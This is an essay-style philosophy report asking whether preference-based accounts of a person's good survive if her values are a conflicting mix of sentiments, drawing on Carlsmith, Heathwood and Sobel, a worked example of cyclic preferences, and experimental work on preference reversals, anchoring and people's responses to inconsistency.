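# Can a preference-based account of the good survive if a person's values are an unstructured mix of sentiments?

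## The claim that values are a mix of sentiments, and what it threatens

### Preference-based accounts of the good

A preference-based account of the good holds that something is good for a person, or good relative to her, because of her preferences, desires or values. Some versions take those attitudes as they stand, but most correct them first. Nearly everyone grants that people often want what is good for them. Subjectivists, as holders of preference-based views are called, go further. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes them as claiming that the right sort of desire makes a thing good for a person and does not merely track what is good for her. Hedonists usually appeal to pleasure instead, and objective-list theorists hold that things like knowledge or friendship are good for a person whether or not she cares about them.

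The preference-based account of the good is old, but it became popular fairly recently. Some leading ancient and medieval philosophers considered the view and rejected it. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that a man calls good whatever he desires. Heathwood suggests in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) that the first in-depth discussion of the view may be in Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics*. Economists adopted it in the twentieth century, at first because they needed something they could measure, and later economists came to think that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. John Harsanyi wrote that the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual "can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

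The main attraction of a preference-based account of the good comes from the philosopher Peter Railton's idea that what is good for a person must connect with something she would find at least somewhat compelling if she were rational and aware. It is hard to see how anyone benefits from things that will never appeal to her. Another attraction is that desires are ordinary psychological facts, so an account built on them seems to need no separate realm of values. Finally, if a person only ever has reason to do what satisfies her desires, and she always has some reason to do what is in her interest, then her interest must depend on her desires too.

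Actual desires make a poor guide, though. Heathwood imagines badly wanting a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Sobel describes the opposite case, a man who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. The standard remedy is to ask what the person would want after an idealization procedure, which is a specified improvement such as giving her full information or removing inconsistency. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) calls the resulting view idealizing subjectivism. On this view, a thing is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have a favourable attitude to it after some idealization procedure.

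David Enoch argued in 2005 that subjectivists have no right to this remedy. Charging a watch's batteries makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to repair. Sobel replies that someone who wants a thing while having a false picture of it does not, in a sense, want that thing as it really is, so having an accurate picture of a thing is part of wanting it. This seems right for the pie and the pineapple, but it helps much less with someone who sees all her options clearly and still feels several pulls at once.

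Much of what people want from idealization is of that second kind. Carlsmith lists eight people whose attitudes seem to need correcting. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a non-conscious robot. Giovanni has three moral intuitions that cannot all be right. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she did not have it. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco for a holiday, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays for each swap. According to Carlsmith, Alfred's is basically the only case that fits the model of a straightforward mistake about means. In most of the others, the procedure has to favor some of the person's attitudes over others.

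"The good" can mean a person's welfare, which is what is good *for* her, or it can mean what she has reason to pursue. Her reasons can extend well beyond her welfare. For example, a woman who gives up a career to nurse a parent may do what she has most reason to do and still make her own life worse. Sobel treats well-being as a large source of a person's reasons, but not the only one. Heathwood writes about welfare, while Carlsmith's "valuable relative to an agent" roughly means that something gives the agent reasons.

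The difficulty that follows applies to accounts of both welfare and reasons, because both draw on the same attitudes. Sobel thinks that what he says about welfare carries over to reasons. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason*, a paper on Bernard Williams, attributes to him the belief that what an agent has reason to do is essentially indeterminate, in part because imagination, not rules, guides deliberation. On this reading, one of the best-known defenders of the view that a person's reasons must connect with her motivations concedes the indeterminacy.

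### An agent with a slot and an agent without one

Carlsmith brings out the difficulty with an imaginary robot, Clippy, that maximizes paperclips. Suppose its programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" into one readable place in its architecture, a "utility function slot". (A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent prefers it.) Clippy's behaviour then *reveals* its values but does not constitute them, since anyone could read them off the slot. One can give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence and check at each step that the goal has stayed the same, but this is hardly necessary, because reading the slot is enough to learn what is valuable relative to Clippy.

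Carlsmith thinks human beings have no such slot. Their beliefs, values, heuristics and cognitive procedures form "a jumbled, interconnected mess", which a friend of his described, with some disappointment and horror, as "an unholy and indeterminate brew of these … sentiments". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) uses "sentiment" broadly, for non-cognitive attitudes of all kinds, from emotions and feelings to desires and plans. This report also uses the word broadly, for the raw attitudes a person has (likings, aversions, loyalties, ambitions, moral feelings) before anyone imposes an order on them.

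If a person's values are an unstructured mix of sentiments, it is not obvious how an idealizing subjectivist can separate good idealization procedures from bad ones. With Clippy, one can require that the procedure leave the values unchanged. With a human being that requirement has no content yet, since on this view her values just are whatever the procedure produces. Nor can the subjectivist pick the procedure that gets the right answer, because there is no right answer until a procedure has produced one. Yet some procedures are plainly bad. Brainwashing or a blow to the head could make a person want above all to eat bricks, and nobody thinks that bricks are therefore valuable relative to her now.

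"Mess" runs together at least three claims, and a reply that deals with one of them may leave the others standing.

An unstructured mix may contain attitudes that conflict, but conflict alone is not much of a threat to a preference-based account. *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (Hausman 2012) distinguishes partial evaluations, which rank options by one criterion, from total evaluations, which rank them by everything the person thinks relevant. Hausman's example is Margaret Thatcher, who might object to state provision of health care on ideological grounds and favour strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. When partial evaluations conflict like this, the agent must adjudicate between them to construct a total ranking. Someone with many conflicting sentiments and a settled rule for adjudicating would be in Clippy's position, though her values would take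 longer to state.

Another is that the attitudes depend on one another. Carlsmith's Betty feels passionately about a cause because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice. If she understood this, she would lose the passion. So it may be impossible to correct one sentiment without changing others, and since beliefs are part of the mix too, even new information can change what a person wants for its own sake. The result of reflection may then depend on where the person starts. It is path-dependent if it depends on the order in which they meet facts, arguments or experiences.

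The last claim is that nothing in the attitudes settles which of them has authority or how much each one weighs. Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadistic desire is a higher-order attitude, an attitude about one of her own attitudes. Both are still just desires, and being about the other desire does not obviously give the wish more authority, even though most people will side with it at once. On weights, Robert Nozick held that reasons do not come with weights already attached, and that a decision "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them". If he is right, how much a person's loyalty counts against her ambition may not be settled until she decides.

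I think this third claim is the most serious threat to a preference-based account, but it depends on the other two, because authority would not matter if the sentiments agreed.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the challenge looks like this.

1. A person's preferences, desires or values, actual or corrected, fix what is good for her and what she has reason to pursue.
2. They can do this for a given choice only if they rank the options, at least well enough to put something on top.
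3. Her actual attitudes are a mix of sentiments that conflict, depend on one another and carry no marks of authority, so as they stand they often supply no such ranking.
4. Different idealization procedures would turn the same mix into different rankings.
5. Neither the facts about the world nor her own attitudes single out one of these procedures as the right one.
6. So in many of the cases where her sentiments conflict, there is no fact about which option is best for her, or which she has most reason to pursue.

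The conclusion is a claim of indeterminacy, not ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps in a person's ranking that she could fill in exactly one way, by learning or reflecting more, from gaps she could fill in several ways. A gap of the first kind has an answer that she has not found yet. Steps 4 and 5 amount to the claim that many gaps in people's rankings are of the second kind.

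The conclusion also leaves some judgments about a person's good intact. Carlsmith points out that hardly any of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximizing helium, and he thinks it would be a real mistake for him to do so. The argument raises a problem when a person's sentiments conflict over options she takes seriously, and those tend to be the choices on which she most wants guidance.

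Someone who denies premise 1 gives up on preference-based accounts altogether, as objective-list theorists do. Every other reply tries to keep the account.

Two groups reject Premise 2. Some add up the desires that a life satisfies, giving stronger desires more weight, so the person never has to rank anything. Heathwood takes a similar approach to the cherry pie, without idealizing the eater's desires. Eating it is good in itself for the eater, but bad overall because it frustrates so many of the eater's other desires. Others say that an account of the good need not always identify a best option. They replace the complete ordering, which compares every pair of options without cycles, with a partial ordering, which also has no cycles but leaves some pairs uncompared.

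Denying premise 3 means claiming that people's values have more order than Carlsmith allows. Perhaps a person's inconsistent choices are noisy expressions of a single consistent ranking. Or perhaps she has only a stable core of attitudes that make her who she is and that any idealization must preserve. Carlsmith acknowledges that he *assumes* there is no slot and that this may be an important point of dispute. The assumption is largely empirical, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

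Premise 4 fails if a person would reach roughly the same result whichever reasonable procedure she followed. Carlsmith mentions the hope of such convergence several times, and his view is roughly that it might happen.

Those who reject premise 5 argue that some procedure is privileged. Full-information theorists choose the one that shows a person all the relevant facts. Others appeal to coherence. At a minimum, this means that her attitudes contain no cycles or contradictions, and on stronger readings they must also support one another. Still others choose the procedure based on the person's own attitudes about how to reflect, but Carlsmith thinks this approach also runs into conflict and circularity.

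Carlsmith accepts most of the argument. He writes, "Actual human agents are not yet fully made", and concludes that some choices have to create a person's standards because she has no finished standards for them to conform to. He keeps premise 1 in a way, since the standards are still hers, but gives up the hope that she could always find out what they are.

### Mara

Each of these replies sounds better in the abstract than when applied to a particular person's decision. Suppose Mara can accept a job abroad (A), quit her present work to write a book (B), or stay near her ill father (S). Three sentiments bear on her choice, and the numbers represent how strongly each one favours each option.

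| | Job abroad (A) | Book (B) | Stay near father (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Love | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Independence | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Each of Mara's sentiments consistently ranks the job (A), the book (B) and staying for her father (S). Ambition ranks them A, B, S, love ranks them S, A, B, and independence ranks them B, S, A. The trouble starts when she combines these rankings by following the majority of her sentiments on each pair of options. Ambition and love favour the job over the book, ambition and independence favour the book over staying, and love and independence favour staying over the job. So she prefers A to B, B to S, and S to A.

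This pattern is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox, in which a majority of voters prefers each candidate to the next in a cycle. The same thing can happen within one person, and it happens to Mara even though she has neither misread her feelings nor miscounted them.

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose Mara holds the job offer and will pay a small fee for any change she prefers. She pays to give up the job and stay with her father, pays again to write the book instead, and pays a third time to get the job back, which leaves her where she began and three fees poorer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences notes, this works only if she can trade the options alongside money and will always pay some fee for an option she prefers, whatever she has traded before. These conditions are plausible for postage stamps, but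 less plausible when one option is staying with a dying father, whom nobody can leave and come back to at will.

A simpler complaint fits her case better. She wants her preferences to guide her choice among the three options, but for each option there is another she prefers, so her preferences rule out all three.

Mara could break the cycle by reversing one of her three preferences. Carlsmith supposes that Francene would do this after reflecting on her losses, and would rank New York first, then San Francisco, then Los Angeles. But such losses are only a reason to break the cycle somewhere. If Mara reverses her preference for S over A, she gets A, B, S, the ranking from ambition. Reversing A over B gives B, S, A, the ranking from independence, and reversing B over S gives S, A, B, the ranking from love. Each reversal therefore lets one sentiment decide the whole ranking. The demand for consistency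 does not settle which sentiment should decide, which is the problem of authority again.

The problem may lie with the majority rule, which treats the three sentiments as equals and ignores their strengths, so her ambition's 10 against 0 counts for no more than a 4 against 3. According to the same encyclopedia entry, people commonly use majority rule to combine the wishes of different persons. They don't commonly use it to combine aspects of a decision, because it requires that the aspects matter equally. The alternatives have problems too. Adding the scores produces a ranking at once, provided that a point of love is the same size as a point of ambition and that the value of one consideration does not depend on how the others turn out. Intuitive weighing, which most people use, has no efficient mechanism for keeping the results consistent. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved in 1986 that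 no rule working from the separate rankings alone can meet four plausible-looking conditions and always yield a complete ranking without cycles. Their result does not apply to rules that use strengths, but those rules require accepting that the strengths are meaningful.

Separating welfare from reasons does not solve Mara's problem either. Suppose that only self-regarding sentiments count towards her welfare, and that her love for her father is not one of them (a doubtful supposition, since devoted people do seem to benefit when things go well for those they love). The remaining sentiments, ambition and independence, both favour the book over staying, but they conflict over whether the job is better than the book and whether it is better than staying. So it is still unsettled whether the job or the book would be better for her, and all three sentiments count again when she asks what she has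 reason to do.

Even so, Mara's values are more orderly than Carlsmith claims real people's values are. She has three separate sentiments, each with a tidy numerical ranking. A proposal that cannot help her is unlikely to help a real person, and even one that does may work only because her values are so orderly.

Mara's psychology need not determine how many sentiments she has, yet the result of the vote can depend on how we count them. Suppose love gives the job 2 points only because her father would be proud of her, and the hope of making him proud is also a large part of her ambition. Then the two votes by which the job beat the book come partly from a single source, and it is unclear whether they should count as two. Or suppose her independence is really a taste for solitude plus a dislike of taking orders, and each of these ranks the options as independence did. If we count them separately,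 the job and the book tie, two against two.

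## Experiments on whether people have settled preferences

Psychologists can test Carlsmith's picture of the human mind, at least partly. Someone with settled preferences should rank the same options the same way however an experimenter asks about them, and since the 1950s researchers have looked for cases where people don't. Most of these experiments use gambles and household goods, which are easy to control but very different from choices about a dying father or a career.

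### Choices that go round in a circle

Mara's cycle closely resembles one found in an experiment about marriage partners. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Each partner beats one rival on two of the three traits and loses to the other on two, so a student who chose by counting traits would prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Seventeen of the 62 students had cyclic preferences, all in this direction.

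May took this as evidence against utility theory, because a utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. He suggested that in many economic situations the theory cannot describe people's existing preferences even approximately.

That seems too strong for this experiment. The other 45 students faced the same conflicting traits and still ranked the partners consistently, perhaps because they cared much more about one trait than about the others. The partners were also hypothetical, and some of the 17 may have been close to indifferent between them.

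Critics of later work on circular choice add that repeated choices can look circular even if the person's ranking never is. Suppose a student ranks the partners x, y, z on some days, y, z, x on others and z, x, y on the rest, equally often. Over many days he will pick x over y two times in three, y over z two times in three, and z over x two times in three, even though his preferences are not circular on any single day. These critics think that nobody has yet shown beyond reasonable doubt that individuals have intransitive preferences. They may be right, but that would not help a preference-based account of the good much, because its defenders would then have to explain which day's ranking determines what is good for the student.

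### Choosing one gamble and putting a higher price on the other

Preference reversals are much easier to produce than cycles. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value (the average payoff over many plays). In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94. Subjects first said which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced each bet separately. If both answers reflected a single preference, the bet they chose would also get the higher price.

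In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose the safe bet over the long shot about half the time. They then imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. But 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in *every* pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and the ratings were just as high when they went on to reverse themselves, so indifference does not explain the reversals. Carelessness doesn't explain them either. On the psychologists' model of random error, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but choosing the safe bet and pricing the long shot higher made up 42.5% of all responses, while the opposite reversal made up 3.1%.

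A second experiment, with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets, suggests how the reversals arise. These students named the highest price they would pay for a bet, which made reversals less common (27%, against 13% for the opposite kind). Across the pairs, the amounts they stood to lose correlated with their choices (0.82) but showed no such correlation with their prices. The size of the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's correlated with the prices (0.55) but almost not at all with the choices (−0.03).

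Lichtenstein and Slovic think that someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. So the same person weighs the same features of the bets differently depending on whether she is pricing them or choosing between them. This is fairly close to what one would expect if Nozick is right that reasons do not come with weights already attached.

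Because students might not take imaginary bets seriously, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a third experiment in which 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Each student made every choice and named every price three times, with reminders of his earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed whenever they had chosen the safe bet, and another five did so some of the time.

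Economists were still suspicious of preference reversals. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". But Collins and James (2015) report that the reversals survived Grether and Plott's changes to the method, though James Cox and Grether later reduced them in 1996. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went in both directions about equally often, as one would expect from random error.

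Subjects may have improved because they had a settled preference between the bets all along and needed practice at expressing it in money, or they may have had no such preference until practice gave them one. Both explanations predict that experienced subjects will be more consistent, so we cannot tell from the improvement which is true.

### Answers made up when the question is asked

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, argued for something like the second view. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether he would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of his social security number, and then named the most he would pay. Although these digits have no bearing on what a keyboard is worth, students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered between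 about two and three and a half times as much as those in the bottom fifth.

The students were much more consistent when they compared the products with one another. Nearly all of them would pay more for the better of two wines. The arbitrary number seems to have raised or lowered their prices overall while leaving much of their ranking of the products in place. This makes the result less damaging to a preference-based account, which needs a ranking but not prices. The result is still somewhat damaging, because the most someone will pay for a keyboard reflects how she ranks it against everything else the money could buy.

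Later researchers found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects of arbitrary numbers on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named the payment they wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise. The effect was again smaller and not statistically significant. A meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), *Anchoring in Economics*, found a moderate effect on average, with a lot of variation between studies. The effect is probably real, but the first experiment doesn't reliably show how large it is.

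Findings about moral opinions are harder to dismiss than findings about keyboards, because people are more likely to have deep convictions about morality. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) studied moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in Sweden to mark how far they agreed with a series of moral statements. Some were general principles and others were about current controversies, such as government surveillance of e-mail. A trick in the paper form then replaced two of the statements with their opposites but left the person's marks in place, so that someone who had opposed surveillance now appeared to have supported it. The experimenters asked people to explain their answers.

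Participants did not notice most of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one of the two. Many also argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

Some of this may be misplaced trust. People have good reason to believe that a form in their own handwriting records what they think, and someone who sees an unexpected answer may assume she had a reason for it. The experiment also doesn't show whether these people would have acted on the reversed opinion. But it is evidence against the idea that people report their moral views by looking inward and reading off an answer, because then they should have noticed that the answer on the page was wrong.

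### Ratings that shift to fit a choice

None of these experiments tests whether attitudes depend on one another, which requires observing whether a change in one attitude changes another. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) did roughly this in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*. They asked students to rate how desirable they found various features of a job, such as the salary, the commute and the office, and how much each feature mattered to them. The students then considered two job offers that combined these features, each better than the other in some respects, and rated the features again.

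By then, students rated the features of the job they favoured more highly, and those of the other job less highly, than they had when they rated the features in isolation. In one version, the experimenters gave one of the jobs a very attractive location. This made students more likely to favour that job, and it also changed how they rated features unrelated to location.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to work out a person's good by listing her sentiments, scoring them and adding up the scores. The scores are supposed to be inputs to the decision, but these students partly adjusted them to suit the decision they were already leaning towards. If Mara had started to lean towards the job abroad, she might have reported less love of independence than she did a week before and taken this for a discovery about herself. Her attitudes would then support one another better than before, but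 this would be because she was already leaning towards the job.

The shifts do not seem to last, though. In a follow-up, *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon and colleagues found that the ratings drifted back towards their starting points, and that most of the change had gone a week later. So these students had fairly stable attitudes to return to. But the jobs they chose between were hypothetical. Someone who takes a real job lives with the choice for years, and her attitudes may never return to where they were.

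### What people do when someone points out the inconsistency

A defender of preference-based accounts can reply that many of these inconsistencies are slips. On an idealizing view, a person's good depends on what they would want after noticing and correcting them. How people respond when shown that their answers conflict is therefore relevant.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this with the 11 students who had reversed their preferences in the roulette experiment. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter had taken them through a money pump. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their original answers reflected how they really felt about the bets.

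A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records Lichtenstein's interview with a student who had three times chosen a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over a bet with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. But he had priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein showed him how he would lose points as a result. He would buy the long shot from her for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and then sell the safe bet back to her for 401, leaving him with no bet and 149 fewer points. He saw the problem immediately and agreed that he might have to change something.

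Then he tried to work out what to change. He could lower his price for the long shot to 399, but he said he would do this "just to make myself look rational", because he would not part with the bet for that little. Or he could choose the long shot instead, but he would be less happy playing it. By the end of the interview he had found no change he could sincerely endorse.

This is one student under a good deal of pressure, so I wouldn't conclude much from his case alone. But it does illustrate the difficulty about authority. Although he accepted that his answers were inconsistent and had all the relevant facts about two very simple bets, he couldn't tell from this which answer he should change.

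People also stick to their answers in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, a person can have $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. In the second, she can have an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, and many people choose the chance at the larger prize. But the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. People who make both of these choices therefore violate the sure-thing principle, which says that a part two options have in common should make no difference to which of them a person prefers.

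Leonard Savage, who defended the principle, found that he had made the same pair of choices. He changed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested whether other people would do the same. They gave subjects arguments for the pattern of choice opposite to their own and let them choose again. Violating the principle was still the most common response. Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage’s axiom now?*, ran a similar test on 147 subjects with real money at stake, and the violations persisted.

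The most detailed evidence on the other side comes from Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, which rules they wanted their choices to satisfy. To give the answers consequences, they let subjects hand a decision over to a rule. For example, if someone adopted transitivity and then chose gamble A over B and B over C, the rule would pick A over C for her. Subjects preferred to let a standard rule decide about 85% of the time. They adopted the opposite rules, such as one that would pick C over A, only about 10% of the time, so they were not just accepting every rule they were offered.

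Subjects then chose between gambles that the experimenters had picked because people often break the rules on them. Adopting a rule did not help subjects follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, and the difference was not significant.

Finally, subjects saw each broken rule next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. Out of 468 violations, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47%, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the inconsistency in place in 37%. The results varied a lot from rule to rule.

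| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: make the same choice each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: a gamble chosen from three is also chosen from two of them | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: swapping one shared part of two gambles for another changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
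| Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: choose the gamble with the better chance of beating any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

When people did resolve a conflict, they usually sided with the rule. This somewhat supports the idea that a person's higher-order attitudes about how to choose can have authority over her particular choices. Some of the remaining inconsistency was probably due to fatigue. In a version of the experiment where deciding for oneself cost a dollar, subjects left 33% of violations unrevised at their first chance and 65% at their last.

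But there are reasons to be careful with the 47%. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data rule by rule, counting each person more equally. They asked whether people were more willing to bring their choices into line with a standard rule than with its opposite, and found robust evidence of this only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Too few people had adopted the opposite of the consistency rule to allow a good comparison.

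They also ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule about irrelevant alternatives. The pattern held but was far weaker. People who had adopted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, against 71% in the original laboratory data on the same measure. The online figure for the opposite rule was 7%. However, 51% of the online participants had adopted the opposite rule, so many of them may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

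How the experimenter raises the conflict may also matter. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes experiments that first ask people to endorse a rule in the abstract, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, from those that confront people directly, as Humphrey and Kruse did. Someone who has just endorsed a rule may feel more bound by it than someone who only hears an argument for it. If so, which of her attitudes prevails depends partly on which one she voiced first, a small case of path dependence.

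The two kinds of experiment are easiest to compare on the independence rule, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle, and their results there look fairly similar. In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that subjects changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of the cases where they had violated it. The figure for the opposite rule was also 31%. Subjects with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the rule (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% and 30%). The more reflective subjects therefore dropped the rule more often, which is the opposite of what one would expect if dropping it were just a failure to think.

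Transitivity is the rule that matters most for a case like Mara's, and people seem willing to correct violations of it. However, Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three sets of gambles used to test transitivity, one gamble was clearly better than the others. Someone who breaks the rule there has probably not been paying attention and can easily see which choice to fix, whereas Mara has been paying attention and could reverse any of her three choices.

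Nielsen and Rehbeck did not set out to study how the revised choices differed from the originals, for instance whether people became more cautious. So it is unclear whether even the people who restored consistency would have done so in the same way on another day. One participant said that the choices that had broken the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and reported switching them all to match the rule. It sounds as if this person had no firm preference in those cases and was glad to get one from the rule.

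### Broad values over the years

On the whole, people's answers to questions about what matters in life don't change much over the years, though one would expect them to if people made up all their preferences on the spot. Psychologists usually study this by giving the same people questionnaires, some years apart, on broad values such as achievement, security, tradition and concern for others. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that their values were fairly stable. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, found that values also changed slowly among Dutch adults over twelve years.

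This is decent evidence against an extreme version of the claim that values are an unstructured mix. A person who cares a lot about her family at 40 will most likely care a lot about them at 50, and seeing an experimenter's numbers in between is unlikely to change that.

But psychologists in this research often use "stable" to mean rank-order stability, which is high if the people who care more about achievement than others do still care more about it years later. Because this measure compares people with each other, it can be high even if each person is quite unsure how much achievement matters to her compared with family ties.

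Someone whose values stay the same for decades may still not know what to do when two of them conflict. How much Mara cares about her father and how much she cares about her work could both have stayed the same since she was 20. If anything, this would make her choice harder, because she could not expect either feeling to pass.

### From gambles to the things people care about most

Conflict is the best supported of the claim's three parts. People's criteria conflict, and different ways of asking elicit different criteria, even when real money is at stake and people are reminded of their earlier answers. It is less certain that these conflicts often lead to true cycles of preference. The evidence that attitudes depend on one another is good but narrower, because it mostly concerns hypothetical choices and the changes in attitude tend to fade.

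The claim that nothing settles which attitude has authority, or how much each one weighs, is the hardest to test. The experiments suggest that weights often vary with the question, and that well-informed people sometimes see an inconsistency but find no way to remove it that they endorse. They also suggest that most people give a few simple rules some authority over their choices. But a person who cannot say how much something matters to her may not know yet. To show that there is no fact to know, an experimenter would need to have the same person reflect equally well in two different ways and see whether she reached different conclusions. This is impossible because she cannot forget the first reflection before starting the second. Experimenters can instead have similar groups of people think in different ways, as Ariely and colleagues did with their arbitrary numbers, but thinking briefly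 about a keyboard is not much like reflecting carefully on how to live.

How people price mugs and gambles is also limited evidence about their deepest concerns. Most people have never had a reason to decide what a 33% chance of $16 is worth to them, so it would be surprising if they had an answer ready. Lichtenstein and Slovic themselves thought rough pricing methods might be quite sensible, because they save effort and usually give results not much worse than the best available. A person has much less reason to save effort on a decision that will shape the next ten years. Pricing reversals also seem to come largely from the difficulty of converting odds into dollars, which someone deciding whether to look after her father doesn't have to do.

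Repetition and feedback made people more consistent about gambles, but the largest choices in life offer very little of either. Mara cannot choose repeatedly between nursing her father and pursuing a career, then compare the results. The experiments closest to what people care about, on marriage partners, job offers and moral opinions, also found instability, though no participant had to live with her choice.

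I suspect that people's attachments are usually much more settled than the rates at which they would trade one attachment against another. Mara can be certain that she loves her father and have no idea how many years of her work that love is worth. The long-term studies of values are mainly evidence about attachments, while the reversals and shifting ratings are mainly evidence about trade-offs, so the two sets of findings don't contradict each other. For a preference-based account, this means that a person's sentiments may be a fairly reliable guide to which things are good for her, but a much less reliable one when she has to give up one of those things for another.

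## Counting satisfied desires without putting them in order

If people's attachments are more settled than the rates at which they would trade one for another, it makes sense to look for an account of the good that needs only the attachments and their strengths. Actual-desire theories are the obvious candidates. They hold that a person's life goes better for her the more it satisfies the desires she actually has, not idealized versions of them. Mara cannot both go abroad and stay near her father, so some of her desires will go unsatisfied whatever she does. On this view, that is just a fact about her circumstances, and we can count her desires without first putting her sentiments in order.

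### Desires that rest on false beliefs

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, gives the simplest version of the theory. It counts only basic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Someone who wants to switch on a CD player only to hear a song gets no separate benefit from switching it on. Satisfying a basic desire is good in itself for the person, frustrating one is bad in itself for her, and the amount of good or bad equals the intensity of the desire. The value of a life is then a sum:

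value of a life = total intensity of satisfied desires − total intensity of frustrated desires

The desire also has to last until the person gets what she wants. If Mara wants fame today and becomes famous in ten years, when she no longer cares, her fame adds nothing.

Heathwood applies the reasoning from the cherry pie case to a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. To show that the drink is still good in itself, Heathwood compares two versions of the man's next few minutes, before any illness. The version in which he drinks is clearly better than the one in which he stays parched. The sum for his whole life already includes the desires that the illness would frustrate, so the theory gets the river case right without appealing to what he would want if he knew about the pollution.

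Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, also defends actual desires against informed ones, and replies differently to two kinds of false belief. The first kind is about means. Suppose Mara wanted the job only to pay for her father's care, and the salary turned out to be too low. Heathwood reports that Murphy thinks instrumental desires don't exist. If they don't, Mara only ever wanted the care, and taking the job satisfies no desire. The second kind causes people to want things for their own sake, as when someone takes up climbing because of an invented family story and comes to love it. Murphy sees no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it.

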